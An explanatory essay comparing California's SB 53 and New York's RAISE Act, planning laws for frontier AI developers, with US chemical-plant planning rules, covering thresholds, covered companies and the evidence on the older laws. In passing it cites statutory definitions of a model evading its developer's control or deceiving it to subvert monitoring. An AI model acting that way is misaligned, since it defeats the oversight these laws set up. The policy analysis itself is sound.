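# Frontier AI safety laws covering a few developers, compared with planning laws covering thousands of plants

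## What do the planning laws for industrial plants and for AI developers require?

A planning mandate is a law that requires each covered organisation to write and follow its own plan for reducing a risk, without specifying the plan's contents in detail. American legislators have used such laws since the late 1980s to make industrial plants cut their use of toxic chemicals and guard against explosions and leaks. These laws now cover thousands of plants. In 2025 California and New York adopted planning mandates for the companies that train the most powerful AI models, perhaps five to fifteen firms. The two statutes are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York has since amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53.

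The industrial laws have a record of several decades, and the AI laws have almost none. How well the history of the industrial laws predicts the future of the AI laws depends partly on whether both require the same things. They share an outline but differ on basic points, such as whether anyone checks the plan and whether the organisation has to carry it out.

### Three ways to regulate a chemical tank

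Scholars call regulation that requires firms to plan "management-based regulation". The name comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A rule can apply when a firm plans, when it acts, or when it produces results, some of which affect other people.

Three kinds of rule could apply to a plant with a single tank of chlorine. A technology-based rule applies to the firm's actions. The government prescribes the equipment, such as a double wall and a particular model of relief valve, and an inspector checks that it is there. A performance-based rule applies to the result. It might limit how many kilograms of chlorine may escape in a year and leave the choice of walls and valves to the plant. The inspector then needs a way to measure the escaped chlorine. A management-based rule applies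 to planning. The plant must work out how the tank could fail, choose its own safeguards, write them down, train its staff in them, and check from time to time that they work. The inspector reads the plan and, if the law also makes it binding, compares it with what people on the site are doing.

Coglianese and Lazer tie the choice between these kinds of rules to two costs. If the firms in an industry are similar and their technology changes little, the government can afford to find a good technical fix and require every firm to use it. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let firms find the least expensive way to meet it. The chlorine tank fits neither case well. Waterworks and chemical factories both store chlorine, and a valve that suits one site may be wrong for another. An inspector also learns little about the odds that a tank will burst next year from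 the fact that it has never burst. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because a firm knows its own operations far better than the government does. They add that managers may find rules they wrote themselves more reasonable, and may find better solutions if they are free to experiment.

They also call these benefits only potential. A firm knows more than the regulator, but it has no particular reason to spend money on other people's safety or share what it knows. Unless the law gives it one, it may write an impressive plan and not carry out the expensive parts.

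AI development meets the conditions for planning laws in a slightly different way from chemical plants. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its members have similar operations at any one time and keep similar technology over time. Plants fail mainly the first test, because there are thousands of them with very different operations. A dozen companies training large general-purpose models have much more in common, but they fail the second test because their methods can change within a year. Catastrophic risk from a model is also at least as hard to measure as the risk of a burst tank. The argument for planning laws in AI therefore depends on rapid change and hard-to-measure harm, and much less on variety among companies. A regulator overseeing ten fairly similar firms might one day learn enough to write more specific rules, which is hard to imagine for thousands of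 different plants.

### What a plant must do

Massachusetts has the best-known pollution-prevention planning law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination, and to industry's acceptance of compulsory planning as a way to avoid outright bans on chemicals. A plant that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse where each one enters the site and where it goes, then draw up a plan for using less. A state-authorised pollution-prevention planner must certify that the plan meets the act's criteria, and the plant must send the state a report on its planning.

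The plant does not have to carry out its plan, so the act is, strictly, only half a planning mandate. The act also sets no target for reductions, and the plan is kept from the public as proprietary information. The owner of the chlorine tank could study a substitute, have the study certified, and lawfully go on buying chlorine. The act assumes that firms often overlook savings because looking for them costs money, and that managers who are required to look will find some changes worth making anyway. By 2006, Coglianese and Nash counted 14 states with similar laws.

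Two federal rules address sudden accidents, and both legally require a plant to follow its own written plans. They followed the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a standard for chemical processes, and OSHA issued it in 1992 as the "process safety management" standard.

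The core of that standard is a process hazard analysis. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the plant analyzes each process that involves more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Storage counts as a process, so the tank is included. The plant ranks its processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could hurt and whether there have been incidents before. For each process, it identifies what could go wrong and the safeguards it has or could have, from early-warning devices to training. It then uses the analysis to write operating procedures, one set for normal running and another for emergencies, which the workers concerned must be able to consult. The plant revises these procedures when equipment or knowledge changes, certifies them every year, and audits its compliance every three years.

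OSHA's standard protects the people who work at the plant. For people who live nearby, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Risk Management Program, or RMP, in 1996. The agency's own overview, in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), lists what a plant must do once it holds more than the threshold quantity of a regulated substance:

- It carries out a hazard assessment, which includes an analysis of the worst-case release and a review of past accidents. For the tank, that means estimating how far a cloud of chlorine could travel if the contents escaped.
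- It documents a management system and runs a prevention programme, meaning the safeguards, procedures and checks that keep the chlorine in the tank.
- It prepares an emergency response and coordinates it with local responders.
- It files a risk management plan with the EPA that summarises all of this. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, a web page for regulated facilities, the plant must revise and resubmit the plan every five years.

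The EPA applies these requirements in three tiers, according to the danger to the neighbours. Program 1, which imposes minimal duties, covers a process that has had no accident with consequences beyond the site in the past five years and has no school, hospital or other public place within reach of its worst-case release. Program 3 covers processes that fail this test and either come under OSHA's standard or belong to certain industries. Its prevention rules are practically the same as OSHA's, so one management system can satisfy both agencies. Program 2 covers all other regulated processes, and the EPA designed it largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses. It does not require, for example, a formal procedure for managing changes to equipment or a safety review before start-up.

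The EPA and state agencies may inspect a plant without warning. They can check whether the plan meets the rule and whether the plant follows its plan.

### What a large AI developer must do

Both AI laws begin with a threshold of computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications by its developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has some light duties. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The RMP tiers depend on a plant's accident record and on who lives close enough to be affected by an accident, whereas the AI tiers depend on size, which is easier to verify but a weaker indicator of danger.

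The plan must address catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York uses the same definition. Neither state's act covers ordinary harms, such as biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice to one patient.

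The developer's first task is to write a frontier AI framework and publish it on its website. The framework is the counterpart of the plant's risk plan, and both statutes list the same ten subjects for it. The developer must describe:

- how it decides that a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what mitigations it then applies;
- how it reviews those assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
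- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- how it manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The other subjects are national and international standards, internal governance, and the process for updating the framework itself. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, calls the required frameworks identical, but the difference in wording could matter if an attorney general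 ever argues in court that a framework is too vague.

Both statutes require the developer to write the framework, implement it and comply with it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe the kind of material it removed and why.

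Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than the day of release, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that AI companies commonly publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains all this information.

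Some of the risk arises before release, when only the company's own staff and software use the model. For that stage, the public sees only the general approach in the framework. Every three months, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. In New York it goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which has to agree to any different schedule.

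A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the report goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

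The definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm. These are theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is something like a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer whose frontier model was stolen would apparently have no incident to report under these provisions if the theft had not yet led to death or injury.

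Each state's attorney general enforces its law through civil lawsuits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation by a privacy research group, gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest firm that can count as large, with revenue just above $500 million, and negligible for the biggest companies. The fines alone will hardly deter anyone. If the penalties work, it will probably be because a public lawsuit over broken safety promises harms a company more than the fine does.

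Each state also has provisions that the other lacks. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement about its identity and owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. The New York office may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements.

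Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of developers from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can choose to follow the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs up to the chapter writes a safety framework and submits reports on its models to the European Commission's AI Office.

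### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What the organisation writes | Must it carry out the plan? | Who sees the plan | Checks and renewal | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act | Analysis of chemical use and a plan to reduce it | No | The plan stays private; the state receives a report | An authorised planner certifies each plan | State environmental agencies |
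| OSHA process-safety standard | Hazard analysis and operating procedures for each process | Yes | Workers on the process can consult the procedures | Yearly certification; compliance audit every three years | OSHA |
| EPA Risk Management Program | Hazard assessment, prevention programme, emergency response, summary plan | Yes | The EPA; the public can get some of the information | Unannounced inspections; new filing every five years | EPA and state agencies |
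| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework, a report for each model, internal-use summaries | Yes | The public, apart from redactions; internal-use summaries are confidential | The developer's own yearly review | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Yes | As in California | The developer's own yearly review; new disclosure statement every two years | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services |

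In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify an industrial plant's plan, but the public can't see the plan and the plant doesn't have to follow it. California requires an AI developer to follow its plan, which anyone can read, but nobody has to approve the plan first. Like California's law, the federal chemical rules make the plan binding, but they prescribe more of the analysis that comes before it, including an analysis of a worst-case release.

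SB 53 sets no such minimum. It lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides how high to set its danger thresholds and how much mitigation is enough. As the law is written, a company that faithfully follows a lax framework is in a better position than one that sometimes breaks an ambitious framework. That gives lawyers a reason to prefer modest, flexible promises. Publication gives companies a reason to promise more, because rivals, journalists and employees can see how little a company has promised. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a company can claim beyond its framework, though it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Which incentive is stronger depends on how companies behave and can't be determined from the statutes.

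### What is in force, and when

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a practitioners' summary from July, lists the framework, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower rules as already binding. Most of what starts in 2027 is reporting by the state itself. California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly report on critical safety incidents. The attorney general is to start publishing anonymised reports on whistleblower disclosures at the same time.

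The amended RAISE Act takes effect on that same day, 1 January 2027. Until then, a large developer has only California's duties to meet. From that date, if an incident falls under both laws, the developer will have to meet New York's shorter deadline. New York's first yearly report on incidents follows a year after the Act takes effect.

A valid federal law or regulation could still override the state statutes, which lawyers call pre-emption. A court would make the final decision on whether it does. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Under the RAISE Act, the New York office may already designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that meets the federal standard then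 satisfies the New York duty by sending the state copies of its federal reports. SB 53 itself overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onwards that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The older industrial rules are less settled than the new AI ones. The EPA added requirements to the RMP in 2017, withdrew most of the new accident-prevention duties in 2019, and added more requirements in 2024, including third-party audits and an analysis of safer technologies. In February 2026 it proposed to rescind or modify much of the 2024 rule. The EPA estimates that this would save industry roughly $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly because plants would no longer have to implement safer technologies. The proposal would either drop the audits at once or keep a modified version for ten years. Several of the duties at issue would otherwise begin in May 2027,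 according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In August 2026 the EPA's web page still listed the change as a proposal, and the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year. The proposal would keep the basic duties from 1996, which are to assess the hazard, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and file the plan.

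### Four effects of numbers

Two laws with the same clauses could work differently if one covered ten firms and the other covered thousands of plants. The number of covered organisations can change four things.

Scrutiny per firm is the staff time, expertise and access the regulator has for each covered organisation. Peer learning happens when covered organisations use one another's methods, mistakes and results to improve their plans. Norm convergence happens when they come to adopt similar practices, which may be stricter or laxer than before. Regulatory capture happens when someone steers regulation or its enforcement towards the regulated firms' interests and away from the public's.

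## How many developers do the AI laws cover, and will the number stay small?

All four effects depend on how many organisations a law covers. The EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 12,000 facilities. The heavier duties in the two AI laws probably apply to five to ten companies today, but neither state has published a count.

New York will publish the first list of large frontier developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* prohibits these companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It also requires the new office in the Department of Financial Services to publish a list of the companies that have filed one. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) named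 OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must use it.

The list may still omit a developer that should be on it, because each company decides for itself whether it meets the definition. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. California keeps no such register, so a company that decides SB 53 doesn't apply to it doesn't have to notify anyone.

### What the two tests measure

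The two tests are training compute above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company meets the computing test by starting a large enough training run, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, so it can come under the law before it has a finished model. Buying access to somebody else's model does not count, however heavily a company uses it.

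According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and exempts qualifying research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The revenue test counts income from every source, including Google's search advertising, so a small AI team inside a very large company meets it automatically. The test matters much more for a start-up, and it applies with a delay. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties only in January 2027.

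Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue, but they can rarely check how much computing power it uses, because developers seldom publish this. Many of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of well-known models and published its forecasts in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). When a developer releases too little information for a direct estimate, the group uses indirect evidence. To find models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to have passed that mark. This is a sensible way to find candidates, though a model trained unusually efficiently could appear to have used more compute than it did.

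### Which companies qualify

xAI has the clearest technical record. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 operations. The affiliate rule removes most of the doubt about its revenue, since xAI merged in 2025 with the social network X, which takes in well over $500 million a year.

OpenAI is about as clear a case. In 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, only OpenAI and xAI were above both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold, then $100 million, according to public information.

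Anthropic does not publish its training compute, but its revenue is in the billions of dollars. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report on the portal, lists Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that must register.

Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the laws cover them depends only on the computing power used to train their models. Epoch puts Google's first Gemini Ultra above 10^25 operations and Meta's Llama-3 70B just below. Both companies have trained larger models since and have very likely passed 10^26.

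After these five the answers get less certain:

- **Microsoft** has the revenue, and it sells access to OpenAI's models on a large scale. That does not make it a frontier developer. It qualifies only if it has trained, or started to train, a large enough model of its own.
- **Amazon** is in much the same position. It sells other companies' models and also trains a family of its own, called Nova, whose computing power is not public.
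- **Mistral**, the French developer, is far smaller. Its revenue in 2025 was probably below $500 million, which would leave it with only the light duties in 2026 even if one of its models passed 10^26.
- **Chinese developers** vary. Alibaba and ByteDance easily have the revenue, while DeepSeek's finances are private. The computing power behind their newest models is uncertain for all three. New York's act would apply to a Chinese company that passed both tests and served users in New York, although the state might struggle to get a filing or a fine out of a company with no office or assets there.

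That makes five probable companies and perhaps two to four possible ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a similar range, "approximately five to eight", and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The range is best read as an informed guess, because Brookings does not explain it and also states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold. That statement conflicts with Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. It also fits poorly with Brookings' own list, since a company with no qualifying model, finished or in training, would not be a frontier developer.

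The other common figure, five to fifteen, comes from Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the EU's Code of Practice, includes a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, and they had repeatedly told the European Commission's AI Office so. This was an assumption about how the Commission ought to apply the law, whose computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. It supports the idea that a detailed safety regime suits a small group of companies, but it is little evidence of how many companies meet the legal tests in California or New York.

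### Ten companies against 12,000 sites

The RMP's 12,000 plants are a national total, and state pollution-prevention laws cover far fewer. The best-known of these laws, in Massachusetts, covers only a few hundred. Compared with a state office that deals with ten AI developers, Massachusetts covers perhaps thirty or fifty times as many plants, and the RMP more than a thousand times as many. On numbers alone, lessons from Massachusetts therefore apply more readily to the AI laws than lessons from the RMP.

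The numbers are also hard to compare because the AI laws apply to developers, while the RMP applies to "stationary sources", the Clean Air Act's term for what are in effect sites. The sectors that the EPA lists include crop production, food manufacturing, paper mills, refineries, warehouses and utilities. A company with fifty such sites files fifty plans and counts fifty times. Google would count once under the AI laws, with a single framework for every frontier model it trains, wherever those models run.

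Counting models instead of companies gives a bigger number. In May 2025 Epoch forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, up from about 10 a year earlier. Epoch counts training runs that start from scratch, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 was made by training V3 further. The AI laws require a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version, so an official count of reports could be well above Epoch's count of models.

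The laws can also be compared by the paperwork they produce. If 12,000 facilities each refile every five years, the EPA receives about 2,400 plans a year. Under California's or New York's law alone, ten large developers would produce ten reviewed frameworks and 40 summaries of the risks from internal use each year, or 50 documents in total. About 20 new models a year would add 20 transparency reports, or more if modified versions are included.

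| What is counted | Chemical plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that must have a plan | About 12,000 RMP facilities; a few hundred plants in Massachusetts | Probably five to ten companies |
| Hazards inside them | One or more chemical processes at each site | About 30 models by the start of 2027, in Epoch's forecast |
| Main documents in a year | About 2,400 refiled plans | About 70 for each state, assuming ten developers |

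The ratio is therefore more than a thousand to one by organisation but, for each state, only about 35 to one by document. Which measure is better depends on the question. Documents are the better measure of how much there is to read, although a safety framework and its supporting evidence may take far longer to assess than a routine plan for a chlorine tank. The number of companies matters more for questions about rivalry, copying or lobbying. Each developer applies one framework to all its models, so thirty models do not give regulators thirty independent plans to compare.

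A model is also harder to track than a tank of chlorine, which stays at one address until somebody moves it. A developer can run the same model in several data centres, sell access to millions of customers and use it internally to write code for the next model, all at the same time. The laws deal with this by placing most duties on the company, so regulators don't have to count every copy.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

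Epoch first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from how much developers spend on hardware, how much computing that money buys and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. From this distribution, it counts the models above a given threshold.

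In the middle scenario, training compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and 235 notable models pass 10^26 operations by 2030. The count is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and 528 in an aggressive one. All three scenarios predate most of these models, and they probably undercount later years because Epoch's dataset leaves out many models that are far from the frontier. At the time of the forecast, Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 operations, but only 156 were notable enough to include. Even the lowest scenario is a large increase from the handful in 2025.

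The increase comes mostly from the threshold being fixed. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training run would be about 2,000 times bigger after five years, and a run of 10^26 operations would no longer be unusual. The number of models near the frontier grows much more slowly. Epoch expects 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A threshold that rose with the largest run could therefore keep the number of covered developers small. But a developer could not tell whether it was above such a threshold without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and regularly announce a new threshold.

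The EU faced this problem first. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. In their statement, the chairs of the drafting accept that this threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. They ask the Commission to raise it, to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, to explore thresholds based on capabilities, and to say publicly that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a threshold ten times higher, like the one in the American laws, will fall behind the frontier only about 18 months later than the EU's.

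More models need not mean more companies. Hundreds of models could come from the same ten developers, and the revenue test excludes most newcomers.

The revenue test does not permanently limit the number of developers covered, though. Thousands of companies worldwide earn more than $500 million a year from banking, cars, telephones or medicines, and the laws would cover any of them that also met the computing test. A training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024, which is 14% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million but less than 1% for one with $10 billion. The price falls as chips improve. Most of these companies will presumably keep renting models from specialists, because training a mediocre one is a poor use of even $50 million. If a few dozen trained their own, the laws would cover a very different group from the one legislators had in mind.

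Fine-tuning could have the same effect sooner, because it counts towards the 10^26 operations. Suppose a large bank downloads a freely available model trained with more than 10^26 operations and trains it a little further on its own documents. If the original training counts towards the bank's total, the bank becomes a large frontier developer after spending very little. National Law Review says only that fine-tuning and material modifications "require closer assessment". New York's office could settle this in its rules, and its answer may affect the number of covered companies more than changes in hardware prices.

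California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The law firm ZwillGen notes that one purpose is to keep the definitions in line with federal and international usage. But only the legislature can raise the threshold, and if it hasn't done so by the time the threshold is out of date, the law will cover more developers.

### Choosing companies instead of models

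One response is to base the trigger on the company instead of a model's training compute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development.

Much of the risk that the laws address comes from the company as a whole rather than from a single model. Weak security exposes all of a developer's unreleased models to theft, and a developer that uses AI to do its own research runs risks that no single model's training compute reflects. Training compute is also becoming a rougher guide to capability, since developers can improve a model through better methods or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A spending trigger would also be harder to avoid deliberately. Brookings reports a worry that companies will keep their training runs just below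 10^26 operations. A company can plan a run to end at 9 × 10^25, but it can't easily compete at the frontier while spending as little as a small firm.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already tie their heavier duties to a company's revenue. Research spending would be a better trigger, because revenue measures sales. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product. A company like that could train the most capable model in the world and owe only the lighter duties, whereas a trigger based on research spending would apply the heavier ones.

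A spending threshold would require accountants to decide which research counts as AI, and it might cover a carmaker with a large self-driving programme that poses none of the catastrophic risks in the statutes. Companies could move spending to partners to stay below the threshold, much as Brookings' critics expect some to restructure to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. The more serious objection is that a small team with a modest budget could do great harm by copying a frontier model's abilities or removing the safeguards from a published model. A test that covered any company above either a spending threshold or a regularly updated compute threshold would close some of these gaps, but it would also cover more companies.

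The chemical rules treat small operators differently. The RMP covers a farm-supply dealer with enough ammonia, whatever its revenue, because coverage depends on the quantity of the dangerous substance. Below that quantity, the Clean Air Act's General Duty Clause still requires owners to handle extremely hazardous substances safely. The AI laws have no equivalent duty for a developer whose models fall below 10^26 operations. They can also exclude specialised models, such as those trained only on biological data, because the definition requires a general-purpose model. ZwillGen points out that legislators acknowledged in SB 53 possible future risks from smaller systems and the need for later legislation that does not depend on computing power alone. Such legislation would cover developers that the present tests leave out, but a state's list of covered companies would probably no longer fit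 on a single page.

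## Did planning laws work for thousands of plants, and could the same be measured for ten developers?

In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that larger factories release each year. Stavins and Miller report in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* that reported releases of more than 300 chemicals fell by over 45% over the next two decades. Planning laws can't account for the whole fall, because only 14 states had one. A simple before-and-after comparison in Massachusetts would overstate the effect of the state's 1989 act, because plants in states without such an act were also cutting releases.

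### A comparison of 31,000 plants

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, addressed this problem by comparing the change in releases at plants covered by planning laws with the change at uncovered plants. She had several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in the 14 states that adopted these laws in the 1990s and some in states that did not. A recession or a cheap new solvent that affected both groups equally would not bias the comparison.

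But a state whose voters care about pollution may pass a planning law and also put pressure on its factories in other ways. Bennear therefore controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, the characteristics of plants and their parent firms, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. These controls help, but they can't rule out the effect of differences between states that nobody measured.

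In their final report to the EPA on the grant behind Bennear's research, Stavins and Miller write that covered plants cut their toxic releases by 30% more than uncovered plants. This could mean two things. If uncovered plants cut releases by 20%, for example, covered plants might have cut theirs by 26%, which is 30% more than 20%, or they might have ended up 30% below the level they would otherwise have reached, a total cut of 44%. Either would be a respectable result for laws that mostly required managers to study their own plants.

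Covered plants were also more likely to carry out source reduction, which means changing a process or material so that it creates less toxic waste. This makes it easier to believe that the laws caused the fall in releases, since the plans were supposed to produce source reduction. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention*, which draws on records of 370,000 source-reduction projects, estimates that an average project cuts releases of the targeted chemicals by 9–16% in the year a plant carries it out. Bennear also tested whether covered plants reported fewer chemicals, but her main findings concern only the quantity released and source reduction.

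The 14 laws required public progress reports as well as plans, so the 30% figure measures the combined effect of both. Some evidence suggests that disclosure alone would have done less. In a separate study of chlorine manufacturers, Stavins and Miller's team found that plants reporting to the federal register were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology. That is only one industry, but it is a reason to doubt that publication will account for most of the effect of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

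It is harder to establish how long the extra reductions lasted, and the grant report gives no figure. They may fade, because a plant should find the cheapest reductions when it writes its first plan and may find very little by its fifth.

### What plants release and what they report

Bennear's data came from the plants themselves. A paper by Michael Kraft and colleagues in the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) repeats the agency's own warnings about the register. Many of the figures are estimates rather than measurements, and companies estimate in different ways. If a plant uses the same poor method every year, the error may largely cancel out when researchers look at changes, but if it switches methods, its pollution can appear to fall when nothing has changed at the site. For most of its early years, the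 register also gave the public only the pounds released, without accounting for how toxic each chemical was or how many people it reached.

Reporting thresholds can also make a plant's releases appear to fall when they have barely changed. A plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dipped below the threshold. Its reported releases have fallen from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, its actual releases have fallen only to 995 pounds.

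Massachusetts collects data on chemical use as well as releases, and some plants there explain why they stopped reporting a chemical. The researchers used this information to estimate that up to 40% of the state's reported decline might come from plants dropping below the thresholds. This upper bound assumes that a plant keeps releasing the chemical indefinitely at the last level it reported.

The federal thresholds apply in every state, so they distort Bennear's comparison only if covered plants drop below them more often than uncovered plants do. It therefore doesn't follow that 40% of her effect is false. But covered plants may well drop below the thresholds more often, because the planning laws encourage them to use less of each chemical. A small, real cut in use would then show up in her data as a large cut in releases.

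In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (2011), the Brandeis University economist Linda Bui examined a wider set of state programmes, from free technical advice to penalties for failing to report. She followed 7,157 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that releases were about 12% lower after a state adopted a programme. Many of these programmes did not require a plan, so the 12% is not a direct check on Bennear's 30%.

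Some of the programmes increased the state's ability to monitor polluters, with odd results. Filing fees, which give officials another occasion to look at a plant's figures, were associated with higher reported releases in states that had acted early. Penalties for not reporting were associated with lower reported releases, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily check. Bui attributes the fee result to nervous managers who, unsure of the true figure, err on the high side because over-reporting is less likely to bring a fine. On this account, higher reported releases may not mean more pollution.

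In a revised version of the paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011), Bui and Kapon found that the federal register had mislabelled many of the chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, and they corrected the errors. In the corrected data, fees were associated with a rise of almost 22% in reported releases, and penalties with a fall of about 23%. Both effects came almost entirely from chemicals under the Clean Air Act, which regulators can verify more easily. Ease of verification therefore can't fully explain why fees raised the figures and penalties lowered them. Both versions still suggest that a change in monitoring can move reported numbers in either direction, whatever is happening to the pollution itself.

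Bui also found that some programmes lost their effect. In the states that acted first, releases fell sharply after educational outreach, but the reduction shrank over the years. She suggests that plants may cut releases partly to head off stricter rules, then relax when those rules don't come. She leaves open whether the improvements were permanent.

Together, these studies make it likely that planning laws reduced toxic releases in the 1990s. It is much less certain how large the reduction was or how long it lasted.

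### Fewer chemical accidents, for unknown reasons

The record on sudden accidents is weaker, although accidents are easier to recognise than slow leaks. The number of accidents that plants had to report under the Risk Management Program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a drop of 45%. The EPA uses these figures to defend its proposal to cut back the 2024 rule, arguing that the older requirements were working well enough (Holland & Knight, *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, 2026).

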